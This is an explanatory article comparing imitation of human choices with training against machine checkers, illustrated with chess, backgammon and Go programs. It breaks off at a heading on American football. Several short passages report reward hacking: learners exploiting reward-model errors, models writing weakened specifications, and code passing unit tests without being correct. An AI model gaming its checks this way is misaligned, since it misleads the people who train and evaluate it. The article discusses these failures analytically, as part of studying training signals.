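# Imitation of human choices versus machine-checked signals in training AI systems

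## Copying choices and learning from a checker

Imitation learning trains a computer system to make decisions by showing it decisions that people have made. The system receives a record, such as the moves of several million online chess games or the answers that hired writers gave to sample questions, and learns to predict what the person did in each case. Engineers also call this behavioural cloning. The main alternative is to let the system make its own decisions and have a checker, a procedure outside the system, score them without reference to what people usually do. Examples of checkers include the rules of chess, which determine who has won; a chess engine, which is a program that calculates ahead to find strong moves; a program that verifies proofs; a suite of tests for a piece of software; and a court's record of whether a released defendant turned up for trial.

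Human choices and machine-checked signals often agree, because skilled people mostly choose well. They differ where people share a mistake or the checker has a fault. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice between them as a practical matter. Collecting demonstrations is often easier and safer than writing down a numerical reward, and a learner may exploit a reward in ways its designer never wanted. Trial and error looks better when attempts take little time and effort, as in a good simulator, or when the available expert is inconsistent or not very good.

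### Situations, actions and values

A situation, s, is what the decision-maker faces, such as a chess position, a question, or a patient's file. An action, a, is something the decision-maker could do next. A policy, π(a|s), is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation.

The human frequency h(a|s) is the fraction of the time that people in situation s chose action a. If 1,000 players have reached a position and 600 of them moved the knight, h for the knight move is 0.60. Counting doesn't work for positions that are missing from the data. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a chess study from Google DeepMind, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) point out that virtually every new game contains many positions absent from their training data, which came from ten million games. A network therefore has to estimate h from similar positions.

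The frequencies also describe a particular population. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Maia-3, on fast games that people played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. They gave the model both players' ratings, because beginners and masters play differently from the same position. They also gave it the seven previous positions, which substantially improved its predictions. Earlier moves help because they reveal players' plans, even though the rules require only a full description of the current state.

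The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected result of taking a given action in a given situation, such as the probability of winning. Gammelli and colleagues define it together with the policy that chooses the actions that follow, because the value depends on that policy. A risky chess sacrifice might be worth 0.7 if a grandmaster plays the rest of the game but 0.3 if a beginner does.

Move frequencies and winning chances are easy to confuse because both run from 0 to 1. The frequencies of all the moves in a position must add up to one, so the more often one move is played, the less often the others are. Winning chances don't have to add up to one. In a won position every sensible move may have a winning chance of 0.95, and in a lost position every move may have a chance of 0.05 or less.

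### The two objectives

Training adjusts a policy until some number is as low or as high as it will go. For imitation the usual number is the cross-entropy between people's choices and the policy's probabilities:

L(π) = − Σ h(a|s) · log π(a|s)

The sum runs over the possible actions, and training averages it over all the situations in the record. For a single recorded choice, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the action the person took. The loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities equal the human shares, so training pushes the policy to copy people's choices, including their mistakes. If one player in ten blunders in some position, the ideal imitator blunders there one time in ten. The formula does not include Q, so the severity of the blunder does not affect the loss.

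Researchers usually report success at imitation as move-matching accuracy, the rate at which the policy's top choice is the move the person played. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), a study of predicting individual chess players, also reports perplexity. This is the exponential of the cross-entropy and is roughly the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty, so a perplexity of 3 is like choosing at random among three moves. Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves, which Monroe and colleagues present as the best result so far. Accuracy has a ceiling because people choose different moves in the same position. Where they split 60%, 30% and 10% over three moves, no model can match more than 60%.

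For learning from a checker, the number to raise is the expected score:

J(π) = Σ π(a|s) · C(s,a)

Here C(s,a) is the checker's score for the action. With a faultless checker, C would equal Q. This objective does not include h. The expected score is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the best-scored action, even if no person would choose it and another action scores almost as well. For long chains of decisions, the quantity to maximise is the expected total reward over the whole chain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for language models, in which a program provides the score and a further term penalises the model for drifting from a reference policy.

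Imitation and learning from a checker both adjust the log-probabilities of actions, but they differ in which actions they adjust and how they weight the adjustments. In imitation, each step raises the log-probability of the action that the person took. In the policy gradient, a standard method for learning from rewards that Gammelli and colleagues derive, the system tries an action of its own and then adjusts that action's log-probability in proportion to the score. A checker can therefore teach an action that nobody in the record took, but only if the learner happens to try it. The textbook also describes a hybrid that keeps the recorded action and uses a score to set how strongly the system imitates it.

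### Three moves

Suppose players in a chess position choose move A with frequency 0.60, B with 0.30 and C with 0.10, and the true chances of winning after these moves are 0.50, 0.58 and 0.20. A policy that samples its moves in human proportions wins with probability 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.58 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.494. Always playing the most popular move, A, is a kind of majority vote and wins with probability 0.50. Always playing the move most likely to win, B, wins with probability 0.58.

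| How the system chooses | Chance of winning | Cross-entropy with people |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in human proportions | 0.494 | 0.90 |
| Human proportions at temperature 0.5 | 0.509 | 1.02 |
| Always A | 0.50 | infinite |
| A 5%, B 90%, C 5% | 0.557 | 2.13 |
| Always B | 0.58 | infinite |
| Always C | 0.20 | infinite |

The right-hand column uses natural logarithms. Its value is infinite for any policy that gives zero probability to a move people play, so an imitator never puts all its probability on B, however good B is.

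The last row shows what happens if the checker wrongly scores C at 0.70. A system that follows the checker now plays C every time, so its score from the checker rises to 0.70, but its actual win rate is 0.20. The imitator plays C in only one game out of ten. Other errors of similar size would do less harm. If the checker overrated A at 0.70 instead, the system would play A and win at a rate of 0.50, no worse than the imitator. The damage therefore depends on whether the error changes which move scores highest, and on how bad that move really is.

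Temperature (T), in the second row, is a setting that makes a policy's choices more varied when high and closer to its single most probable action when low. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. At T = 0.5 this squares the probabilities before rescaling, so 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The resulting policy does slightly better than always playing A, because squaring removes most of the probability of the bad move C but still leaves a fair share for B.

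KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence from h to π plus a constant, the spread in people's choices. In the example that constant is 0.90, so the policy that plays B 90% of the time has a divergence of 2.13 − 0.90 = 1.23 from the human one. KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. The divergence from the human frequencies to "always B" is infinite, but the divergence from "always B" to the human frequencies is log(1/0.30), or about 1.20, which is finite because people sometimes play B.

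The chance of winning from one position is a poor measure of a player's strength over many games, which chess measures with the Elo rating. A 200-point lead means winning about three quarters of the points, with a draw counting as half a point. For a lead of d points, the expected share is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Monroe and colleagues put weak players at roughly 500 and the strongest humans at roughly 3000, but the exact numbers depend on who is in the pool. The difference can be large. The biggest network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2895 against people on Lichess and 2299 against other programs there. They suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost games and programs do not, players in the two pools rarely face each other, and programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably.

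### What a checker's score rests on

The rules of a game and a proof checker both give exact results. The rules of chess determine whether a finished game is a win, a draw or a loss, without relying on anyone's opinion. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. But these checks answer only the question they are given. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) concerns tools that use an automatic logic solver to test whether a program matches its specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. When a language model also writes the specification, the tool certifies only that the program matches what the model wrote. The paper cites studies in which models wrote weakened specifications.

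A chess engine's evaluation is an estimate, because the engine cannot play out every continuation. It searches some of them and judges the positions where it stops. Ruoss and colleagues took their scores from Stockfish 16, which they call the strongest engine of the time. Stockfish reports an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a fixed formula converts this into a winning chance, which is about 59% for a one-pawn lead. They gave the engine 50 milliseconds for each legal move. Playing this way, it reached a rating of 2711 in their tournament. When it had about the same total time per position but could spend it on the promising moves, it reached 2935. The same program produced different scores under the two settings, so at least one set must contain errors.

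Learned value functions, networks trained to predict the result, also give estimates, as do some checkers of mathematical answers. A program with fixed rules can fail to tell whether two expressions mean the same thing. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares one such program with 13 language models as answer checkers on 168 cases. It also reports training models on rewards from each kind of checker, and finds that using a strong model as the checker matters most when answers are hard to verify.

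*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* says that frequent feedback for training on code usually comes from unit tests and compiler messages. A unit test runs code on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it checks only part of the code's behavior. For example, a sorting function that drops repeated entries will pass every test whose lists contain no repeats. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes solutions that pass without being correct as the only failure left once a program computes the reward. That seems too generous, since a checker can also reject a correct answer, for example when the answer's form doesn't fit fixed matching rules.

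Recorded outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered or a defendant came back to court, may be solid facts, but they arrive long after the decision, and often after many decisions. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with chess, where the result comes only at the end and the learner has to work out which of its moves led to it. They call this the problem of credit assignment. The chess example also shows that these categories overlap, because the result is an exact measure of the game but a late and imprecise measure of any single move.

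*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, ranks checks by how well they resist manipulation. It ranks running code and physical measurement above learned verifiers because a verifier that is itself a model can be gamed. The survey cites work in which agreement with the truth fell sharply as soon as the reward could no longer be checked mechanically.

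### Human ratings

Much language-model training relies on another signal, human preferences. People say which of the system's outputs they prefer, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with rewards, contrasts this with rewards that a program computes. The program gives the same output the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and isn't affected by flattery. The reward model only approximates people's judgements, so the model being trained can learn to exploit its errors. The guide recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked by a program.

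Ratings are a third signal, distinct from how often people make each choice and from a machine check. Raters can judge answers that no person has written, and can recognise a good proof without being able to produce one, so ratings may train a system to do better than its raters would themselves. But ratings measure approval, so spectators might rate move C in the example highest if it were a spectacular queen sacrifice, even though few players choose it and it usually loses.

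### Who supplies the signal, and in what form

A training signal can come from people or a machine, and it can either name one chosen action or score every action. Imitation, as most people picture it, uses actions chosen by people, while training against a checker uses scores from a machine. Comparing the two therefore changes both the source and the form of the signal, so the result cannot show which of them mattered.

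The expert in imitation learning can be a human operator or an existing control program, as Gammelli and colleagues note. Monroe and colleagues reused the design behind Maia-3 for the engine Leela Chess Zero. They trained the network to predict how Leela's search had distributed its effort over the possible moves in games against itself. Like Maia-3, the network learned to predict choices, but they were an engine's rather than a human's. It played at about 2374 Elo without any search of its own, so predicting choices can produce strong chess when the choices are strong.

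Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks of identical size on different kinds of labels, all produced by Stockfish for positions from Lichess games. One network learned to name Stockfish's best move, which the paper calls behavioural cloning, although the labels are not human choices. Another learned Stockfish's winning chance for every legal move and played the move with the highest predicted chance. When both learned from the same games, the second network was 492 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of about 94%. Part of that lead came from having more training data, because a position has one best move but about thirty legal moves to score. When each network had 40 million data points, the lead fell to 252, or an expected score of about 81%. A third network, which learned a single winning chance for each position, led the best-move network by 264.

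Their main explanation is that a best-move label omits information, such as whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost immediately. They suspect that training on the engine's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test it. The networks also play differently. The one that names a move evaluates the position once, while the ones that predict scores evaluate every legal option before choosing. Monroe and colleagues used single networks both ways and found that evaluating every option added 92 points for one network and 72 for another. If those gains carry over, they account for perhaps a third of the 252 points, and the form of the signal accounts for most of the rest. A network trained on people's moves may then trail one trained on an engine's scores for two separate reasons, and some of the gap would probably remain even if an engine had chosen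 every recorded move.

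## What a learner gets from human choices

### The average of the demonstrators

A policy that samples its choices at exactly the human frequencies does as well as its demonstrators do on average. In the earlier three-move chess position, if each player always makes the same choice, the imitator's winning rate of 49.4% is the weighted average of the rates of the A, B and C players, which is better than the C players' rate and worse than the A and B players' rates.

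Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this in general. In their setting there are k experts, and an expert picked at random labels each situation. The learner minimises cross-entropy with unlimited data and no restriction on the policies it can represent. It ends up with the mean of the experts' policies:

f(a|s) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(a|s)

The expected reward is linear in a policy's probabilities, so the imitator's reward is the mean of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's reward. The paper's Proposition 1 therefore rules out "transcendence", meaning a model scoring higher than the best expert behind its data, for a learner that samples from the frequencies it has learned.

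The proof treats each decision separately. It also holds for whole games if the imitator sees the full history, because its games then have the same distribution as the experts' games. An imitator that sees only the current situation can do better than the experts. Suppose a task has two steps, and one expert always gets only step one right while the other always gets only step two right, so neither ever completes the task. The imitator gets each step right half the time, so it completes the task a quarter of the time.

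Proposition 1 also assumes that every expert is equally likely to label every situation. In practice people write mostly about what they know, so competent answers are already more common in what they write. A model that copies doctors on medicine and lawyers on law can beat any single doctor or lawyer on a mixed exam. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this skill selection. The paper distinguishes it from skill denoising, in which a low temperature removes uncorrelated errors, and from skill generalization, in which varied training data lead the model to combine what different experts know. The framework doesn't cover discovering skills that no expert had.

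### Taking the most frequent action

By Proposition 2, sampling at any low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always taking the most frequent action does. In the three-move position it doesn't, since the most frequent action, A, wins 50% of the time and the B players win 58%.

Propositions 3 and 4 describe cases where taking the most common choice works. In Proposition 3, a single expert knows the best action but sometimes picks at random. The random picks are spread over all the actions, so the best action remains the most common, and a learner that always takes it avoids the expert's mistakes.

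In Proposition 4, each of several experts is perfect in one area and answers at random elsewhere. Suppose there are three experts with equal areas, and each question has ten possible answers. On any question, one expert is right and the other two are each right one time in ten, so the correct answer appears (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 40%, of the time. Each wrong answer appears about 7% of the time. Each expert alone is right 40% of the time, and so is an imitator that samples from their answers, but an imitator that always picks the most common answer is right every time.

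Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained 50-million-parameter networks on Lichess games from January to October 2023, keeping only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks received each game as text, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish at three weak settings, and lost whenever it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

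At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost the same as always taking the top move, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

In 100 games by the 1000-rated network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. The gain in winning chances came from a small number of positions, and in some it was more than five points. A weak player often plays sensibly for a while and then blunders at a critical moment. Different players make different blunders, so the sensible move is still the most common choice, and a lower temperature makes the network more likely to play it.

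Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. In support, they found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. This evidence is suggestive but thin, because it rests on three networks and the common positions are mostly openings. Both successful networks also stopped at about 1500, so a limit on how well a network of this size can play from text alone might explain the pattern equally well. The paper presents the effect as a way to remove errors, not as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

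### When the majority is right

Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, describes how a majority's accuracy depends on the accuracy of individual voters. Suppose a group votes between two answers, and each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below one half. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if p is 0.6, and about 2% of the time if p is 0.4.

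Voters are independent if, once the correct answer is fixed, one voter's mistake doesn't change the probability that another voter is wrong. Voters who learned from the same books, or who are misled by the same questions, are not independent. Suppose that 80% of questions are easy and each voter is right on them with probability 0.7, while the other 20% are misleading and each voter is right with probability 0.2. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority is right on nearly all the easy questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so it is right about 80% of the time instead of 98%, and adding voters does not help.

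Chess allows many more choices than the theorem does, so the best move needs only more votes than any other single move. In the example of the three specialists, 40% was enough. Shared mistakes are just as dangerous, though, because if most people choose the same wrong move, a lower temperature makes the imitator choose it more often.

A network that imitates human choices may also miss the best move where a real vote would have found it. In a new position it has no votes to count, so it has to estimate how people would have voted, and that estimate may be wrong.

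### Errors that build up

A chess player makes dozens of decisions in a game, and each one affects which positions come next. An imitator that makes a mistake can land in a position unlike any its demonstrators reached. It has few relevant examples there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, a problem called compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the number of steps. The reasoning is short. Suppose that the imitator errs with probability ε at each step as long as it is in situations the expert would reach, and that after its first error it may get every later step wrong. In a task of T steps, an error at step one can cost T steps, an error at step two can cost T − 1, and so on. The expected number of lost steps is at most

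ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.01, a learner can lose up to 2.1 steps of a 20-step task and up to 8.2 steps of a 40-step task. If each error affected only the step where it happened, the losses would be 0.2 and 0.4 steps.

DAgger (dataset aggregation) is a remedy from the same line of work. The learner acts, an expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the engineers add these labels to the data and retrain. After a few rounds, the data include the consequences of the learner's own mistakes. If the expert can recover from those mistakes with little added loss, the expected loss grows in proportion to T rather than T². The method needs an expert who is available throughout training, such as a chess engine that can label any position on demand. A database of old human games isn't enough, because the players can't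 label the new positions the learner reaches.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, revised the pessimistic view of plain imitation by showing that the loss need not grow with the square of T. If a game can only be won or lost, the imitator loses at most one game however many moves it gets wrong, so its expected loss is at most the chance that it ever errs, which is at most εT. A record of n games with T moves each contains nT examples, and if a single network handles all the moves, ε can fall roughly in proportion to 1/(nT). The product εT then depends on the number of games and not on their length. This works only if the network can represent the expert's policy and the expert behaves consistently.

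Records of ordinary chess players should reduce the problem of compounding error further, because these players blunder often and the data therefore include many bad positions. Still, there is a hint of the problem in the games of Allie, a network that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained on human games and then entered into online play. Opponents often complained that Allie blundered late in the game, yet in tests on records of human games, its predictions improved towards the end. Compounding error would produce both results, because the tests used positions that people had reached, while Allie's own moves helped create the positions in online play. But the opponents also knew they were playing a program, and the researchers suspect that this influenced what they noticed.

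### How well human moves can be predicted

The original Maia (2020) was nine networks, each trained on players in one rating band between 1100 and 1900. Maia-2 replaced them with one network that takes the players' rating categories as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes its objective as matching human play at a given level, including mistakes. Allie processes the game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text, and also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. Maia-3 returned to using the board as input.

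Later models also use clock times as input. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) trained a small network on 117 million rapid games, which last roughly 8 to 25 minutes, and gave it the last 20 moves and the time remaining. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) added the players' clocks and recent thinking times to the design behind Maia-3.

| Model | Test positions | Moves matched |
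|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating band | Blitz games, 2022 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | Same | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | Same | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | Same | 57.1% |
| Maia-3 | Blitz games, May 2026, similar filters | 57.46% |
| Dziwniel and Lu | Same as the row above | 57.88% |
| Otter | Rapid games, February 2025 | 55.23% |

Otter's figure can't be ranked with the others because its test used slower games, gave equal weight to 11 rating groups and kept the openings, which the blitz tests leave out. Kumar S compares Otter only with Maia-2, using that model's published score of 53.25%, which comes from yet another set of positions. The most direct comparison at the top of the table uses the May 2026 games, where the lead over Maia-3 is 0.42 points. The lead grows to 1.34 points when the test includes very fast games and moves made in time trouble, but Maia-3 never trained on either.

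Studies differ on how much the extra information helps. In Otter, adding the previous moves raised accuracy by 5.2 points, and adding the clock raised it another 2.4. Monroe and colleagues gained only 1.4 points by adding earlier positions to a small version of Maia-3, and Dziwniel and Lu gained 0.7 points by adding the clock. Otter probably gained more because it starts from a weaker base. Without history or clock, it matches 47.6% of moves, well below Maia-2, which also has neither. Some of Otter's later gain may therefore make up for poor use of the board position.

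Much of the remaining error is probably unavoidable. Monroe and colleagues think that accuracy levels off at around 50% for weak and intermediate players, whose play is simple but inconsistent. Otter's results fit this, with 49% accuracy for players rated below 1100 and 57% for those rated between 1900 and 1999. For strong players, the model seems to be the limit, since enlarging the network helps several times more with strong play than with weak play.

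Move matching is also a narrow measure of imitation. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises it for ignoring the natural variability of human choices. Move matching scores only the model's top choice, so a model that gives the human's move a 49% probability and one that gives it 1% can be counted equally wrong.

Blunders show the difference between a model's top choice and its whole policy. Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, and attributes this to their rarity, which gives them little weight in training. The top choice will underpredict them because a blunder is seldom the most common move, but the whole policy need not, since an ideal imitator blunders as often as people do. Dziwniel and Lu checked this by sampling moves from the policy. In positions where players had less than 5% of their time left, people blundered on 11.6% of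 moves and the model that sees the clock blundered on 11.4%. When the researchers kept the same boards but told the model there was plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0%.

### Why a good predictor can be a weak player

An imitator can predict the moves of 1900-rated players better than any earlier model and still play well below 1900. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports this for the original Maia, based on the ratings its public accounts had earned on Lichess. The weakest versions, playing at low temperature, appeared to be stronger than the people they imitated, as the voting argument would suggest. But when the training data came from higher-rated players, the program improved by much less than the difference in the players' ratings. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 was clearly weaker than those players,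 by hundreds of points, except in bullet games, which leave almost no time to think. Similarly, Go networks trained on the games of top players had reached only the middle of the expert range on public servers.

Allie allows a more direct test, because the same network played both by sampling and by taking its top choice. Its inputs include both players' ratings. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues ran 7,483 games against 2,412 people and estimated each version's rating from its results.

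| How Allie chose its moves | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from its policy | 1134 | 2136 |
| Taking the most likely move | 1799 | 2260 |

Sampling reproduced the weak players' level almost exactly. Taking the most likely move instead added 665 points at that level without any new training. At the strong players' level, it added only 124 points and left the program 240 points short. A real vote among 2500-rated players would surely not be that much weaker than the players themselves, so the network seems to predict their votes inaccurately.

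The usual explanation is that strong players look ahead and reject a move if they find a good reply to it. Maia and Allie's search-free versions choose a move from one reading of the position, so they can learn what a strong player's move tends to look like but can't do the calculation behind it. The exception for bullet games supports this explanation, since people have no time to calculate in those games either. So does an experiment by Jacob and colleagues, in which a short search guided by Maia improved the prediction of human moves. The best setting gained 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those at 1500 and 1.1 for those at 1900. For Allie, adding search also closed the gap in strength.

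*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) found the same trend among elite players. It trained two versions of a model that adjusts Maia-3's predictions, one with Stockfish's evaluations of the candidate moves and one without. The evaluations reduced cross-entropy by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. The reduction was largest, at 41%, where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical refutation and the player avoided that move.

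Some of these elite players may have secretly used engines, a real concern in this data. Known bots and flagged accounts made up at least three quarters of the material above 3000 before Carlson removed them. His results from Go make cheating a less likely explanation, though. Search improved the prediction of professionals by 1.8% in games from 2014 and 2015, before strong Go programs existed, and by 2.2% in games from 2025. It made practically no difference to the prediction of amateurs.

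Some of the apparent weakness of imitators may come from mixing hurried and careful moves in the training data, rather than from not looking ahead. Dziwniel and Lu trained one network with the players' clock times as input and one without, and compared the quality of each network's sampled moves with that of human moves. The network without the clock played too weakly when people had plenty of time and too strongly when they had almost none, as expected of a policy that averages over both conditions. The network with the clock stayed close to human quality throughout, even though it does no search. But this result is an average over players rated 1200 to 2500, in positions that people had reached, so there could still be a shortfall among the strongest players or one that builds up over a game.

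A network can play well without searching during the game. The network trained on Leela's self-play does so because its training labels already contained the results of a search. Strong human moves also reflect some calculation, but less of it and with more error.

It is not yet clear whether Maia-3 has overcome the weakness of the original Maia. It improves most at predicting the moves of very strong players, where its accuracy is up to five percentage points higher than that of the previous best model without search. It also predicts moves better than the version of Allie that uses search. This suggests that it has learned more of what strong players calculate. Carlson's results suggest that it hasn't learned all of it, at least above 2800, although Maia-3 has little training data at that level. Both findings concern prediction, and Monroe and colleagues report playing strength only for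 the networks they trained on engine games. To test whether the 2021 result still holds, researchers could set Maia-3 to 1900 and have it play a few hundred games against people with that rating.

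## Where human consensus is wrong

A larger record or a better network brings an imitator closer to what people choose, but this doesn't help where most people choose the same wrong action. Suppose that each person's estimate of some quantity contains a shared bias, b, plus an individual error with standard deviation σ, and that the individual errors are independent. The average of n estimates then has a mean squared error of

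b² + σ²/n

If b is 5 and σ is 20, one person is typically off by about 21, the average of a hundred people by 5.4, and the average of a million people by 5. For the same reason, adding voters didn't help with the misleading questions in the earlier voting example.

Finding a mistake that a group shares requires evidence from outside the group. Games and sport offer the clearest cases, because programs can estimate how good each option was and compare those estimates with experts' choices.

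### Backgammon openings

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around the board in opposite directions. A player who lands on a lone opposing checker sends it back to the start. With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, experts have long argued over how to play the 1. "Slotting" puts a single checker on the player's own 5 point, a valuable place, in the hope of adding a second checker next turn. "Splitting" moves one of the two rearmost checkers forward one step, which is safer but gains less.

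*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that almost all backgammon experts had chosen slotting over splitting for 30 years. Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, had learned by playing against itself. In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published an analysis that used the program to compare the two plays by rollout. In a rollout, a program sets up the position after each play, finishes the game thousands of times with different dice rolls, and averages the results. Splitting had the better average. A few top players tried it and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournament play.

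Robertie (2006), in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, recalls that backgammon players had split with 2-1 for at least a century and a half before the 1970s. Slotting arrived with a new generation, many of them chess players, who built walls of blocking points and decisively beat the older players. Because slotting was only one part of their style, their victories couldn't show whether it helped.

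Ordinary experience could not have settled the question either. In *How to Play the Opening Rolls*, Keith (2006) published rollouts that put the split with 4-1 at +0.0024 points per game and the slot at −0.0063. Wins can count double or triple, so the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Detecting a gap of 0.0087 at two standard errors would take about 200,000 games with each play, which in total is about 22 games a day for fifty years, all opening with a 4-1.

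Computers can play that many games, but their answers changed as the programs improved. The table compares Keith's figures with rollouts that Cattanach (2000) posted to an online backgammon group. The two sets of figures may account for the doubling of stakes differently, so comparisons within a column are the safest.

| Roll and play | Cattanach, points per game | Keith, points per game |
|---|---|---|
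| 2-1, slot | −0.011 | +0.0088 |
| 2-1, split | +0.001 | +0.0045 |
| 4-1, slot | −0.033 | −0.0063 |
| 4-1, split | −0.002 | +0.0024 |

The ranking for 2-1 reversed. Robertie attributes this to back games, in which a player who has fallen behind holds positions deep in the opponent's territory and waits for a chance to hit. Slotting leads to back games more often, and the early programs played them very badly, so their rollouts undervalued the slot. Some top players suspected this in the 1990s, but nobody could prove it. With better programs, the slot gained value on all three rolls. It overtook the split on 2-1 and is nearly as good on 5-1. The old consensus was therefore wrong about 4-1, roughly harmless on 5-1 and, as far as anyone can now tell, right about 2-1. Even 4-1 may not be settled, since Keith notes that the gap has been shrinking as programs get stronger.

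The players who copied the early programs also came to share a new mistake. The Gammon Press' *Split or slot in the Opening* (2021) describes how they concluded from three opening rolls that slotting was nearly always an error, and began to miss strong slots later in the game. They had copied the programs' choices without learning what made slotting good or bad.

A position from the 1988 World Cup final shows a much larger error. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, which gave him four moves of four steps each. He used two of them to hit an opposing checker and the other two to make a blocking point. Three world-class commentators approved, and Tesauro finds it hard to imagine a good human player doing anything else. TD-Gammon made the same hit but used the other two moves to advance a pair of rear checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. Players traditionally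 rejected this because they considered the 21 point the better defensive post. In TD-Gammon's rollout, its own play was better by nearly a tenth of a point.

This rollout used the program to evaluate its own recommendation, and the 2-1 slot shows how a program's weaknesses can distort a rollout. But the margin here is about six times the swing that reversed the conclusion about that play. Tesauro reports that most experts accepted the result and began to value the 17 point more highly in general.

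### Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more of it than their opponent. Teachers used to warn against an early invasion at the 3-3 point, the spot three lines in from both edges of a corner, when the opponent already had a stone on the neighbouring 4-4 point. The invader gains a small corner, but the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board, and most players thought the wall was worth more. Later versions of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, invaded there within the first few moves, and professionals soon adopted the move.

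Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured how well professional Go players played overall. They scored 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the best one found by KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, and measured how much winning chance the professional's move gave up. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of this kind of research, puts the eventual gain at about two percentage points per decision.

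KataGo's scores may be biased in favour of professionals who study with similar programs, because those players will come to prefer the same moves. Shin and colleagues partly answer this by showing that players were doing more than memorising the program's moves. Quality also rose when players departed from KataGo's first choice, when they replied to an opponent who had just done so, and between moves 21 and 50, where nearly every game is already unique. All of these tests still use KataGo's scores, so they can't fully rule out the bias. The review also describes a natural experiment on what caused the improvement. Korean players doing army service, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

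Professionals could compete for decades without finding these improvements because, as in backgammon, small differences in winning chances take thousands of games to detect. To detect a difference of two percentage points at two standard errors, players would need about 5,000 games with each option. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) draws on a database of 118,348 games from more than four centuries, but few positions beyond the first moves occur thousands of times in it.

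When results are so uninformative, players rely on each other. Beheim cites evidence that professionals choose moves partly because they are popular, even after allowing for how well those moves perform. They also defer to prestigious players. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticised a popular eighth move with a respectable win rate, and it soon vanished from professional play. He may well have been right, but the agreement that followed added little evidence beyond his own opinion. An imitator that counted the players' choices would treat each one as an independent judgment.

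A community may even discard an improvement. Shin and colleagues noticed that the quality of the first ten moves seemed to rise slightly and then fall during the 1980s. They suggest that players may have found better openings and dropped them without recognising their value.

Programs have not overturned everything. Beheim found only a modest burst of change in the first two moves, which peaked in 2018, and no new families of openings. His measure compares each period with the one before, so its return to normal means players stopped changing their openings, not that they went back to the old ones. An analysis of only the first two moves would also miss most 3-3 invasions. A similar short burst appeared in moves three to five.

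### Fourth downs in American football

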